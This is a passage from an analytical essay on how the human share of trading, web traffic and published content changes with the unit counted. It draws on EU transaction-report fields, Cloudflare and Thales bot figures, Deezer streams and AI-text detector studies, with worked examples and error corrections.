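Firms have a lot of discretion over which name to report. When a person and a program share the execution of a trade, the firm reports whichever is "primarily responsible". The final rule on investment decisions, reproduced in *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision* by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, covers decisions shared by several people but not those shared by a person and a program. Some firms had asked how to determine primary responsibility, and whether they could name the head trader every time. ESMA replied that each firm was best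 placed to know what suited its own governance. Two firms that work in the same way could therefore report different names.

"Algorithm" also has a wider meaning in field 59 than in the definition of algorithmic trading. ESMA told firms to read it as any system that automatically executes trades without human intervention. A system too simple for its trades to count as algorithmic trading could therefore still appear in the report as the algorithm that executed the trade.

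Many human decisions never appear in field 57. A firm fills it in only when it trades for itself or when a client has given it a mandate to choose investments. If a pension fund chooses the shares itself and sends the order to a broker, the broker leaves the field blank. The human share of completed fields would be too low because it leaves out clients who make their own decisions.

One order can also produce reports that disagree. ESMA (2020) considered a firm that sends an order through another firm's execution algorithm. The first firm names in its report whichever of its own people or programs chose that algorithm, and the second firm names the algorithm. If a person made the choice, execution is 100% human in the first firm's report, 0% in the second's, and 50% if we count both.

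### One hundred trades and three human shares

Suppose that we record one side of each of 100 trades, so that every trade has one investment decision and one execution to classify:

| Kind of trade | Number | Investment decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-making program | 40 | Program | Program |
| Pension fund using an execution algorithm | 35 | Person | Program |
| Trader acting on a program's signal | 15 | Person | Person |
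| Manual trade | 5 | Person | Person |
| Dealer typing in a model's buy list | 5 | Program | Person |

Under the any-stage rule, the human share is 20%, which consists of the signal trades and the manual trades. Crediting each trade to whoever made the investment decision raises the share to 55%, because the pension funds' trades also count as human. Crediting it to whoever executed the trade gives 25%, because the pension funds' trades no longer count as human but the dealer's five trades do.

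The any-stage share can't be higher than either of the other two, because a trade counts as human only if it was human at both stages. If a regulator published only the 55% and the 25%, the any-stage share could be anything from 0% to 25%. To show the actual figure, the regulator would need to read both fields in each report and publish the full table.

These shares also respond differently to change. Suppose the pension funds let a model choose their stocks. The human share of investment decisions falls from 55% to 20%, but the shares under the any-stage rule and the execution rule don't move, because programs were already executing those trades. Anyone worried about people losing influence over investment would miss this change if they used either of those two rules.

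Even the investment-decision share counts trades rather than decisions. An execution algorithm splits one decision into many trades, so all 35 of the pension-fund trades could come from a single decision by one manager. If her algorithm had split the order into 70 trades instead, the human share would have risen from 55% to 67% without anyone making another decision.

### The American tag for manual orders

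CME has a simpler system for its futures markets. Whoever sends an order must tag it as manual if a person entered it directly, or as automated if a program generated or routed it without human intervention. Haynes and Roberts relied on this tag for their figures.

The tag is similar to the EU's execution field. An order from an execution algorithm counts as automated no matter who decided to trade, and an order that a trader types in counts as manual even if a program suggested it. In the example above, accurate tagging would put the manual share at 25%. However, traders apply the tag themselves, so a mistake could easily go unnoticed unless the orders tagged as manual clearly aren't, as when someone sends hundreds a second.

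There is no second tag for the investment decision, so a rise in automation is hard to interpret. According to the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2019), the automated share of livestock futures rose from 45.8% in the two years to October 2016 to 59.5% in the two years to October 2018. Programs may have been making more of the decisions, or the same ranchers and meat packers may have been protecting themselves against price changes as before, through brokers who had started to use execution algorithms. The tag shows only how orders reached the exchange, but Gizmodo's *The vast majority of all futures trading is now automated* described the result as a "largely human-free marketplace".

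### The missing statistics

European regulators could fill in the two-by-two table with real trades, because they receive both fields. No published statistic appears to use either field, let alone both. ESMA's figures for algorithmic trading in 2018 and 2019 came from totals that the trading venues supplied. The Finextra post on the definition predicted that regulators would see far more algorithm codes than personal identifiers in the reports. That seems likely, but there are no public figures to check it against.

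The data could also become less reliable. In July 2026, ESMA proposed to discourage national regulators from acting on errors in certain fields of the reports, according to Linklaters' *ESMA's final report proposes annual net cost savings*. If those fields include 57 and 59, firms will have less reason to fill them in carefully.

### Does a market maker decide to invest?

Another post on Finextra questions whether the distinction between deciding and executing works for market making. A market maker doesn't usually want to own anything for long. If its program has sold more shares than it has bought, the program may raise both its buying and selling prices, which makes other traders more willing to sell to it. Raising the prices could count as a decision to buy, but the program is still offering to sell, and its next trade could be either a purchase or a sale.

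The objection greatly changes the human share of decisions, which was 55% with the program as the decision-maker. If market making involves no investment decision, the 40 market-making trades drop out of the denominator, and people made 55 of the remaining 60 decisions, or 92%. If we instead credit those trades to whoever set the program's limits and switched it on, people made 95 of the 100 decisions, or 95%.

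For transaction reports, naming the program seems most sensible, since the firm is trading for itself and the program determines what it buys and sells from moment to moment. For measuring human influence, it might be better to exclude market making and publish its size separately, because turnover overstates the influence of traders who hold so little.

### Language models that recommend trades

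Language models make the exception for alerts much more important. A program that flags a cheap share leaves most of the thinking to the trader. A language model can read the accounts, compare the company with its rivals, write the argument for buying and suggest how many shares to buy. If the trader then places the order by hand, the model has arguably only informed her, so the trade doesn't count as algorithmic.

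Suppose instead that the model fills in the order form, including the number of shares, and the trader clicks to confirm. This is algorithmic trading under ESMA's briefing because a program determined the quantity, even though the trader approved it. The two cases could differ only in whether she retypes the number, with the model's work and her judgement the same in both.

The briefing narrows the exception somewhat. Its examples of algorithmic trading include machine-learning strategies that don't execute trades themselves but influence what a trading algorithm does. This would cover a model that feeds its forecasts to another program, but probably not one that writes a memo to a person.

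The reporting fields don't capture advice either. The closest rule is in ESMA (2016), whose guidelines cover related fields for identifying outsiders who make decisions for a client. Under these guidelines, recommendations and advice are not investment decisions, so the firm doesn't name the adviser. That is reasonable for a human adviser whose client often disagrees, but it would also leave a model unrecorded when the client always takes its advice.

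When a model does make the decision, the firm enters a code for it in field 57, as it would for any other program. The code has to be unique to the software or trading strategy, but it doesn't indicate whether the program is a learned model or a fixed formula. Even complete data from these fields would therefore not distinguish AI from other automation.

Suppose the managers behind the 35 pension-fund trades start asking a language model what to buy and accept whatever it recommends. In practice, this may differ very little from handing the choice to the model, a change that cut the human share of investment decisions to 20%. But as long as the managers formally make the decision, the share stays at 55%.

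## Counting visitors to the web by requests, visits or time

EU trade reports record separately who decided on a trade and who executed it, but web servers receive no equivalent information about requests. Anyone counting visitors has to guess whether a request came from a person or a bot (a program that runs automated tasks online), so published shares of bot traffic depend on those guesses as well as on the denominator.

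### What happens when a page loads

When someone opens a news article, her browser first requests the HTML, which contains the page's text and layout instructions. The HTML lists the other files the page needs, such as photos, fonts and scripts, and the browser requests those too. The scripts may then fetch more data, such as the latest comments, through an API (application programming interface), a channel that programs use to exchange data. One click can easily produce 50 requests, only one of which is for HTML.

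A crawler, a bot that collects pages for a search engine or an AI company, often needs only the text. AI agents also tend to fetch the raw data without displaying the page, according to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026).

In an invented example, a reader opens four articles. Each takes 50 requests and 3 megabytes to load, and she spends 12 minutes on them in total. A crawler fetches the HTML of 16 articles from the same site in 8 seconds, at 0.1 megabytes each.

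| Unit of count | Reader | Crawler | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML requests | 4 | 16 | 20% |
| All requests | 200 | 16 | 93% |
| Visits | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Data sent | 12 MB | 1.6 MB | 88% |
| Time | 12 minutes | 8 seconds | 99% |

A visit is a group of requests that one visitor makes within a short period, so counting visits only works if the server can recognise the visitor. If the crawler spread its requests over 16 internet addresses, the server might count 16 visits, and the human share would drop from 50% to 6%.

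Data volume mostly reflects who watches video. If the reader also streamed a 3-gigabyte film from the site, people would account for more than 99.9% of the data, but opening the film's page would raise their share of HTML requests only from 20% to 24%.

Time measures attention more closely than requests or visits do. The Washington Times (2026) reported that people still account for most of the time spent on the internet. This is almost certain to be true, because bots load pages much faster than people and don't need to stay on them. For the same reason, time is a poor measure of what bots do. A program that bought every ticket to a concert in two seconds would add only two seconds to the total.

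### Two answers from one network

Cloudflare runs servers that sit between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. On 3 June 2026 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bot traffic had passed human traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history" (Tom's Hardware, 2026). He had expected this to happen in 2027. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the widely repeated figure of 57.5% as bots' share of webpage requests. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported that bots made up 57.4% of traffic to HTML content in the seven days to 5 June.

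Automated traffic makes up a much smaller share of all requests to Cloudflare than of HTML requests. In *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, an April 2026 post on Cloudflare's blog, Wildani and Ahmad put it at 32% of traffic on the company's network, which leaves 68% for people. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which uses data from Cloudflare's public Radar service, gives almost exactly the same figure for April and 34.8% for June. In June, the month of the announcement, people made about 42.5% of the HTML requests on Cloudflare's network and about 65% of all requests.

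Applying the odds conversion used for markets to these two shares implies that people made about 2.5 times as many requests per HTML page as bots did. The ratio in the invented example was 50. The real ratio is much smaller, probably because bots also call APIs and download images, and because browsers reuse saved copies of files instead of requesting them again.

Neither share is wrong, but people tended to drop or change the unit when they repeated the HTML figure. The Washington Times gave it as a share of all internet traffic, and IBM's *The web's top user?* (2026) gave it as a share of HTTP requests, which would include images and scripts. Cloudflare's Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear also dropped the unit in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, where they wrote that agent traffic had crossed a historic threshold, with more than half of the traffic on the internet now non-human. The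 figure measured the share of HTML requests made by bots, not only agents, on Cloudflare's network, which by their own account carries a little over 20% of the web.

Leaving out the unit also makes the bot share seem to have grown much faster than it did. In September 2025 FlowingData (2025), a site about statistics and charts, quoted Cloudflare's estimate that around 30% of web traffic came from bots. Anyone who compared that number with the one reported in June 2026 would have concluded that the bot share had nearly doubled in nine months. As a share of all requests, bot traffic rose only from about 29% to 35% over the same period.

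The timing of the announcement may be related to a change in the chart. Radar's comparison of bots and humans covered all types of content until 20 May 2026, when Cloudflare (2026) added a filter for viewing HTML alone. Prince posted two weeks later. He also said that the crossover had happened over the previous few months and was only now becoming obvious, according to TechSpot's *Bots have officially overtaken humans on the internet* (2026).

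Shares for single countries are even harder to interpret. By TechnologyChecker's count, bots made 76.6% of requests from Singapore in June 2026 and 11.8% of those from Mexico. Singapore has many data centres, where bots run. TechSpot gives a similar explanation for Gibraltar, where bots made more than 90% of requests. People in Singapore could use the web as much as people in Mexico and still make a much smaller share of their country's requests.

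### Whether bots were already ahead

Cloudflare had published shares of HTML requests before. Its review of 2025 sorted the requests into those from people, AI bots, non-AI bots and Googlebot, which got its own category because Google uses it for both search and AI training (Cloudflare, 2025).

At the start of 2025, people made 43% of HTML requests and bots made 57%, including 50% from non-AI bots. The split between people and bots was about the same in June 2026.

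In the first days of June 2025, the lead of non-AI bots over people reached 25 percentage points. People therefore made at most 37.5% of requests, since with any larger share the two groups would total more than 100%. All bots together made at least 62.5%, well above the figure Prince announced a year later.

The gap then narrowed. From September people sometimes made more requests than non-AI bots, and on 2 December people made 47% of requests and non-AI bots 44%. AI bots and Googlebot made the remaining 9%, so bots together still made 53%. PPC Land reported 2025 averages of 43.5% for people, 47.9% for non-AI bots, 4.5% for Googlebot and 4.2% for AI bots. The June 2026 figure is only one point above the 2025 average for all bots, 56.5%.

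People may have gained a majority during the winter and lost it again in the spring. That would fit Prince's account of a crossover in the previous few months, though it would not have been the first crossover.

This comparison only works if the two series share a method. Both count requests for HTML on Cloudflare's network. The 2025 review warned that its shares would differ from Radar's because Radar covered all types of content. The new filter removes that difference, which suggests that the two are comparable, but Cloudflare may have changed how it recognises bots in between. If it did, the 57.5% can't be compared with any figure from 2025, and the claim of a first would lose its support for a different reason.

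Other sources also put bots ahead of people earlier. In IBM's article, Rynne Whitnah, who works on AI at the company, says that bots had, in a manner of speaking, long outnumbered people online through search indexing and scraping (the automated copying of pages). Thales, a French technology group that owns the security firm Imperva, put bots ahead in both 2024 and 2025.

### Figures from Thales and HUMAN Security

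Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026) attributes 53% of web traffic in 2025 to bots. Bots it classifies as malicious made up 40% of traffic, and harmless bots, such as search engine crawlers, made up 13%. Bots' share was 51% in 2024, according to Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the same research.

The 53% falls between Cloudflare's two figures, but it comes from a different population. Thales measures the traffic of the customers it protects, on APIs as well as web pages. Its total therefore probably includes API calls, though Thales gives no formula for it. People cause some of these calls, since checking the weather on a phone sets off several. But APIs also attract bots, and Thales found that 27% of bot attacks in 2025 targeted them.

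| Who measured | Period | What they counted | Bot share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 2025 | HTML requests | 56.5% |
| Cloudflare, via Osmonbekov | June 2026 | HTML requests | 57.5% |
| Cloudflare, via TechnologyChecker | July–September 2025 | All requests | 30.1% |
| Cloudflare, via TechnologyChecker | June 2026 | All requests | 34.8% |
| Thales | 2025 | Traffic to its customers | 53% |

Thales describes the human share as in steady decline, which is true of recent years, but its chart shows the share rising from 54% in 2015 to 63% in 2019 before falling to 47%. Over the whole decade it fell seven points, less than half of the drop since 2019. Osmonbekov reports Thales as saying that bots overtook people in 2023, but the chart shows people at 50% that year and 49% in 2024, and Thales calls 2025 the second year in which bots were ahead.

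HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) focuses on growth. Among the firm's customers, automated traffic grew 23.51% in 2025, while human traffic grew 3.10%. The report also estimates that nearly one in five visits to the median customer's site was a scraping attempt. Using the median gives small and large sites equal weight, whereas a share of pooled requests would mostly reflect the largest sites.

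All three companies sell products that detect, block or manage bots. This affects which data they have, because a site that pays for protection against bots probably attracts more of them than average. It doesn't make the data wrong, and nobody without a large network could collect anything similar. Selling these products may also affect what the companies publicise. Cloudflare's chart could have supported a headline about people making two thirds of requests, but Prince chose one about bots winning. He has also suggested charging bots for access to content, The Washington Times reported, and Cloudflare sells publishers tools for doing so.

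### A falling share with nobody leaving

People's share of web traffic can fall even as they use the web more. If people and bots each make 50 million requests in one year, and human requests then grow 3% while automated requests grow 23% (close to HUMAN Security's rates), the next year's totals are 51.5 million and 61.5 million. The human share falls from 50% to 45.6%.

After five years of growth at those rates, it would be 29%, and people would be making 16% more requests than at the start.

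The human share would also fall to 45.6% if automated traffic stayed at 50 million and human traffic fell by about 16%, to 41.9 million. Since the share is the same in both cases, only the absolute numbers show whether automated traffic grew or human traffic shrank.

Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic to some of the most heavily crawled categories of site fell by as much as 40% in less than a year. Across the whole network, however, Cloudflare's measure of internet traffic, which excludes bots, was 19% higher at the end of 2025 than in January. The human share of HTML requests also rose over the year, from 43% to 47%, whereas figures from Thales and HUMAN Security show people's share of traffic falling in 2025.

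### How much of the rise is due to agents

Prince attributed the crossover to the rapid growth of agents. The most quoted evidence for that growth is HUMAN Security's figure of 7,851% in a year, or roughly 80 times as much traffic as before. At that rate, a site that had ten requests from agents in 2024 would have had about 800 in 2025, which is still less than 0.1% of the total if the site gets a million requests.

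HUMAN Security acknowledges that the growth started from a very low base. Agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025. Crawlers that collect training data made up 74%, and what the firm calls AI scrapers, which fetch current information for chatbots and AI search, made up 24%. AI-driven traffic is only part of automated traffic.

By a rough calculation, agents made too few requests in December to have much effect on the human share. AI bots made around 4% of HTML requests on Cloudflare's network early that month. If 1.7% of those came from agents, then agents made about 0.07% of HTML requests. With all other traffic unchanged, agent requests would have had to grow more than 150-fold in six months for agents alone to lower the human share from 47% in December to 42.5% in June.

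A broader meaning of "agent" makes Prince's explanation more plausible. If the word also covers programs that fetch pages when someone asks a chatbot a question, agents would have started from about 1% of HTML requests and needed to grow about elevenfold. The AI scrapers tracked by HUMAN Security grew sevenfold over the whole of 2025, so such growth would be fast but conceivable. The calculation applies one firm's percentages to another firm's customers, and either answer could be far off. Still, it suggests that ordinary bots, or changes in how Cloudflare counts them, caused part of the change. In 2025, non-AI bots had moved the balance by many points within a few months.

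Agents that pass for people can't explain the rise either. Cloudflare would have counted their requests as human, which lowers the bot share.

### Twenty requests for one question

The shopper who bought running shoes through an agent made only 7.7% of the page loads, although the purchase was her idea. Sandi Besen of IBM Research sees the same problem in the June figures. She says in the IBM article that a search through a research agent sets off about 20 searches.

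Traffic records contain some evidence that people prompt such requests. Cloudflare found that requests from ChatGPT-User, which visits pages when people put questions to ChatGPT, followed a weekly rhythm in 2025 and dipped between June and August, when many students and office workers were on holiday. Holidays would not cause a similar dip in requests from a crawler that collects training data.

One could credit the requests an AI bot makes to answer a question to the person who asked it. In Cloudflare's figures for 2025, even crediting every AI bot request to a person would have raised the human share of HTML requests only from 43.5% to 47.7%. Most of those requests were not made on a person's behalf. At its peak, crawling for training was 32 times as large as crawling in response to users.

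For later periods, estimates of the share of AI traffic that responds to users vary by source. TechnologyChecker reports that such visits made up 3.7% of AI crawling on Cloudflare's network in the third quarter of 2026. Thales put the comparable share at 15% of the AI traffic it could detect in 2025, while HUMAN Security attributed 31.8% of AI-driven traffic that year to ChatGPT-User alone. The firms have different customers and define the categories differently, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is real.

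One bot request can also represent many readers. Whitnah thinks AMP, a Google feature that shows people stored copies of web pages, probably lowers the count of human traffic. If a thousand people read a copy that a bot fetched once, the site records one bot visit and no human visits. Something similar happens when a chatbot answers from pages that a crawler collected months ago. Weiss and colleagues estimate that people now spend only 15 minutes of each hour of online searching on the open web. Much of what looks like people leaving the web may be people reading the same material elsewhere.

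Cloudflare argues that there is no meaningful difference between an assistant booking concert tickets and the person who would otherwise have booked them by hand. That seems right for a ticket seller, but it is less clear for measuring human influence. Someone who reads three reviews of a dishwasher chooses which three to read. If an assistant reads 20 for her, it chooses all 20 and decides what to pass on. Counting its requests as hers hides the fact that the assistant made those choices.

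### Mistaking bots for people and people for bots

All of these shares rely on software that classifies requests as human or automated, using clues such as the sender's internet address, the way the connection is set up, and the browser name sent with the request. Cloudflare calls this information inherently imprecise because the website has no control over the machine sending the request.

Some bots imitate people to avoid detection. In 2025, 41% of the malicious bot traffic that Thales identified claimed to come from the Chrome browser. Other bots route their requests through home internet connections or copy the timing of human clicks. Thales warns that its figures for AI cover only the traffic it can detect, and it believes that much more goes unrecognised.

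Detection systems also mistake people for bots. Hundreds of employees who share one company network can look like a single visitor requesting more pages than one person could, and privacy tools that hide people's addresses cause similar errors. Osmonbekov cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly gave 7% to 15% of real traffic a "soft block", usually an extra step such as a puzzle. This range doesn't directly measure how often firms count people as bots, because a site may challenge a visitor and still record them as human.

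Errors in both directions don't necessarily cancel out. If people make 60 of every 100 requests and the software mislabels one in ten requests from each group, it counts six human requests as bot requests and four bot requests as human, so it reports a bot share of 42% instead of 40%. If it misses half of the bot requests and still mislabels one in ten human requests, the reported share is 26%.

Sometimes the software correctly identifies a bot but not its owner. HUMAN Security found that a significant portion of requests labeled as coming from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots came from somewhere else. Other bots impersonate well-known crawlers because sites often let those crawlers in. These impostors don't change the total bot share, but they inflate the part attributed to AI companies.

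Changes to bot-detection software can look like changes in behaviour. On 24 September 2026 the bot share of all requests on Radar jumped by about two percentage points, and it averaged 39.6% for the rest of the month, up from 35.2% before. The jump came on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classifies as automated, which seems much more likely than bot traffic rising overnight in three unrelated countries. Anthropic's share of requests from verified bots (those whose operators Cloudflare has confirmed) rose from under 2.6% in May 2026 to 12.7% in June, probably because Cloudflare had started to recognise one of Anthropic's programs. Thales reports that the AI bot requests it blocked each day rose from 2 million to 25 million, but adds in a footnote that it expanded its coverage of AI bots that year.

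Agents are likely to make it harder to sort people from bots. Some now work inside a full browser on the user's own computer, and HUMAN Security found that traffic from these agentic browsers grew faster than traffic from other agents. Osmonbekov notes that they routinely get past traditional filters. If someone has such a browser do all her shopping, every page it opens may still count as a human visit. Filters may also misclassify a person as a bot if he reads the news through a VPN (a service that hides his IP address).

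## Counting content by what is published or what is seen

Shares of web traffic don't reveal who makes the content, because people and bots can each read what the other wrote. To find out, one can count either everything published or only what people read, watch or hear. The two counts can differ enormously, because AI has made publishing very cheap while people have no more time for content than before.

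### Music on Deezer

Some of the clearest figures come from Deezer, a French music streaming service that has used software to detect AI-generated tracks since early 2025. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a company statement from October, reported that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. AI tracks account for only 1–3% of streams. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, which usually means that somebody used bots to fake listening and collect royalties.

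| Total | AI share |
|---|---|
| Uploads on a peak day | More than 50% |
| All streams | 1–3% |
| Genuine streams | About 0.15–0.5% |

To get the last row, suppose that 30 of every 1,000 streams are of AI tracks and that 85% of those 30 are fake, which leaves 4.5 genuine AI streams. If the other 970 streams are all genuine, the AI share is 4.5 in 974.5, or 0.46%. Starting from 10 AI streams instead of 30 gives 0.15%. Some streams of human music are surely fake too, but if a tenth of them were, the 0.46% would rise only to 0.51%.

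The actual share of genuine streams could be several times higher. The 85% figure is a maximum for 2025, whereas the 1–3% figure is current.

All of a day's uploads are new, but a day's streams include decades of older songs, none of which came from an AI music generator. The gap between 50% and 3% therefore doesn't show that listeners avoid AI music. A fairer test would compare this month's AI tracks with this month's human tracks, many of which probably have almost no listeners either.

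Counting listeners instead of streams makes AI music look common again. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey itself, 74% of streaming users across eight countries thought they had none.

"At least one" is a very low bar, as it was for trades with a program on at least one side. If 1% of the tracks in playlists were AI-generated and they were spread at random, 57% of people with 84 tracks would have at least one. For people with 840 tracks, a share of 0.1% would produce the same 57%.

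### New pages and all pages

For written content, four studies from 2026 estimated AI's share using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an essay for the Pew Research Center, checked 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 with a detector called Open Pangram. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used 5.1 million pages in all languages from 2019 to 2026, each with at least 500 characters of text. It combined two detectors and corrected for their errors.

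For *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite ran three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles of at least 100 words and averaged the results. Two of the detectors estimate the share of AI text in an article, and for these Graphite counted an article as "primarily AI" if the share was more than half. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole websites rather than individual articles, using 15 pages from each, and counted a site only if AI had written most or all of its informational text.

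| Study | What it counted | What qualifies as AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | Written or substantially edited by AI | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Only those published since ChatGPT's release | Same | Over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | Written or edited by AI | 24% |
| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | Mostly AI | 49.9% |
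| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in early 2026 | Mostly AI | 20.9% |

The first two rows describe the same sample. Much of the web is older than ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, so removing the old pages more than triples the share with signs of AI authorship. The Next Web's *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026) led with the figure for all pages, while TechRadar led with "an incredible 35%" of the newer ones.

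The share of all pages is the better guide to what somebody might come across, while the share of new pages shows changes in writers' habits sooner.

The AI share of new articles and the AI share of all pages can also move differently over time. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles had stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages had been rising faster since then, by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6. A flat AI share of new pages can still raise the overall share. For example, if new pages that were 50% AI replaced a random fifth of the web each year, an overall share of 24% would rise by about 5 points in the next year.

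That doesn't explain why the rise sped up, though. One possibility is that more people now use AI to edit their writing, which Visokay and colleagues would count but Graphite often would not.

### Pages that people are likely to see

AI text is most common on the sites with the fewest incoming links. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that is high for sites with many links from other well-linked sites. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages in the bottom tier, which consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites.

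PageRank can also serve as a crude weight for attention, because it approximates how much time someone clicking links at random would spend on each site. The top tier has about 4% of the pages but 30% of this weight. A rough calculation from the tier figures puts the AI share between 16% and 21% when pages are weighted by PageRank, compared with 24% when they count equally. The range comes from letting the AI share in three of the tiers vary between the second tier's 13.2% and the bottom tier's 27.5%. Real people don't click at random, and many arrive from search engines.

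He and Govindan tested search directly. In 2025 they put 10,000 how-to queries, all titles from the advice site wikiHow, to Microsoft's search engine Bing and examined the sites in the top 20 results. Their data give at least five answers to how common mostly-AI sites are:

| Unit of count | Share that is mostly AI |
|---|---|
| Sites in the results | 2,470 of 59,046, or 4.2% |
| Sites with enough text to classify | 2,470 of 18,169, or 13.6% |
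| Individual results | About 15,000 of 200,000, or 7.5% |
| Searches with at least one such site in the top 10 | 43.8% |
| Searches with at least one such site in the top 20 | 63.5% |

He and Govindan reported the 13.6% and the two figures for searches. The other two follow from their counts, given that each mostly-AI site appeared in 6.1 results on average. Both are too low if some of the sites they couldn't classify were also mostly AI.

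Bing barely penalised these sites, whose median rank was 12, compared with 11 for the others. But a separate Graphite study found that mostly-AI articles largely don't appear in Google and ChatGPT. Both findings could be right, since they cover different search engines and one measures sites while the other measures articles.

Neither study measured how many people opened the pages. Graphite suspects that AI articles get less traffic than human ones but didn't check.

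### Papers that used AI and papers that AI wrote

How much AI text a document needs to be classified as AI can matter as much as which documents are included in the total. Visokay and colleagues tested their detectors on 258 texts that people had written with a language model, which had typically produced 77% of the text. Open Pangram flagged 94% of them as AI, while Binoculars flagged 34%. If the web consisted of such texts, the choice of detector would determine whether most of it was classified as AI or human.

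Mathematics papers show how little "some AI" can mean. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the share of preprints (papers posted online before journal review) acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Only 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

The 25% doesn't mean that AI wrote even part of the text in a quarter of the papers. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) says that he used an AI model to find and check facts, recall words and help with the bibliography, but that all of the writing is human. His essay would appear in a count of disclosures but not in a count of texts written mostly by AI.

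Suppose 50 of 100 papers disclose AI use. In 35 of these, AI only searched the literature or checked calculations. In another 10 it wrote a fifth of the text, and in the last 5 it wrote four fifths. Then 50% of the papers used AI, 15% contain AI text, and 5% are mostly AI text. If the papers are equally long, AI wrote 6% of the words.

Counting AI-written text can also understate what AI did. If a model finds a proof and a mathematician writes it up without AI, none of the text counts as AI-written, although the model made the main contribution.

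Another problem with disclosures is that they depend on honesty and custom. A study of astronomy preprints used an excess of words that language models favour to estimate that more than half of recent papers had AI help, but only a tiny fraction of those declared it. The journal editor telescoper (2026), who describes the study in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, adds that in his experience even authors who declare their use of AI understate it.

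The rise in mathematics could therefore be partly due to mathematicians disclosing their AI use more often. If half of mathematicians had used AI all along, and the fraction of them who disclosed it had grown from 8% to 50%, the share of papers with a disclosure would have risen from 4% to 25% without any change in how people work. That is an extreme case, because the models improved a lot during those months. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, took a slower approach that could help separate changes in disclosure from changes in use. He opened every new paper in two fields for a week in September, noted any AI statement, and set out to contact some of the authors about how they report their methods.

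### Correcting for detector errors

A detector's errors carry over into any count that relies on it, but we can correct the total if we know how often they occur. The correction uses the detector's sensitivity, which is the fraction of AI texts it flags, and its specificity, which is the fraction of human texts it does not flag.

If the true AI share is T, the detector flags sensitivity × T of all texts correctly and (1 − specificity) × (1 − T) by mistake. The measured share is the sum of the two. Solving for T gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

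> true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This formula works for any classifier with two outcomes. In the earlier example of web traffic, software that mislabelled one in ten requests from each group reported a bot share of 42%. The formula gives (0.42 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.9 − 1), or 0.32 ÷ 0.8, which is the correct 40%.

Graphite reports that its detectors wrongly flagged an average of 1.7% of articles from before ChatGPT, which people almost certainly wrote, for a specificity of 98.3%. They missed 1.1% of articles that Graphite had generated with three recent models, for a sensitivity of 98.9%. Correcting the measured AI-generated share of 49.9% for these errors gives (0.499 + 0.983 − 1) ÷ (0.989 + 0.983 − 1), or 49.6%.

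The weak point is the sensitivity, because Graphite measured it only on articles straight from the models, not on drafts that a person had then edited. If the detectors caught only 80% of the AI articles that people publish, the true AI share would be about 62%.

False alarms matter more when AI text is rare. As He and Govindan point out, if 5% of sites are mostly AI and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about one in six flagged sites is human, even if the detector catches every AI site.

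Error rates from one kind of text may be badly wrong for another. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram to flag 1% of human texts in a test collection, then ran it on real pages from before 2022. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. If it flagged 35% of such mixed pages today, with a sensitivity of 72%, the corrected AI share would be 48% using the 1% false positive rate from the test collection, but 15% using the 28.5% rate from real pages.

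The best reason to prefer their 24% to an uncorrected figure is that they estimated false alarms separately for different languages, lengths and types of site, using old pages from the same archive. Their figures for languages other than English are much less certain, because Open Pangram detected only 36% of the AI text in its non-English test.

Even so, their results are hard to reconcile with Pew's. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 33% of English-only pages contain AI text, while Pew's study, by Bestvater and colleagues, found it on 10% of English pages a month earlier, using the same archive and a detector from the same family. Pew's detector had a false-alarm rate of about 1%, judging by the share of pre-ChatGPT .com pages it flagged. With a sensitivity of 72%, correcting for false alarms and missed pages raises Pew's estimate from 10% to 13%. For the true share to be 33%, the detector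 would have had to miss more than 70% of the AI pages.

That could happen if Pew required stronger evidence before flagging a page, and if many of the pages were human writing that AI had lightly edited. The two studies also left out different pages, which may contribute. They agree better on comparisons between types of site: both found about twice as much AI text on .com sites as on .org sites.

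New models can also change a detector's sensitivity without anyone noticing. The method that He and Govindan developed in 2025 initially missed only about 2% of AI sites. In September 2026, they made 67 sites with the website builder Wix, which had just overhauled its AI, and the method missed all of them. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector still caught all of the Wix sites, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for their method.

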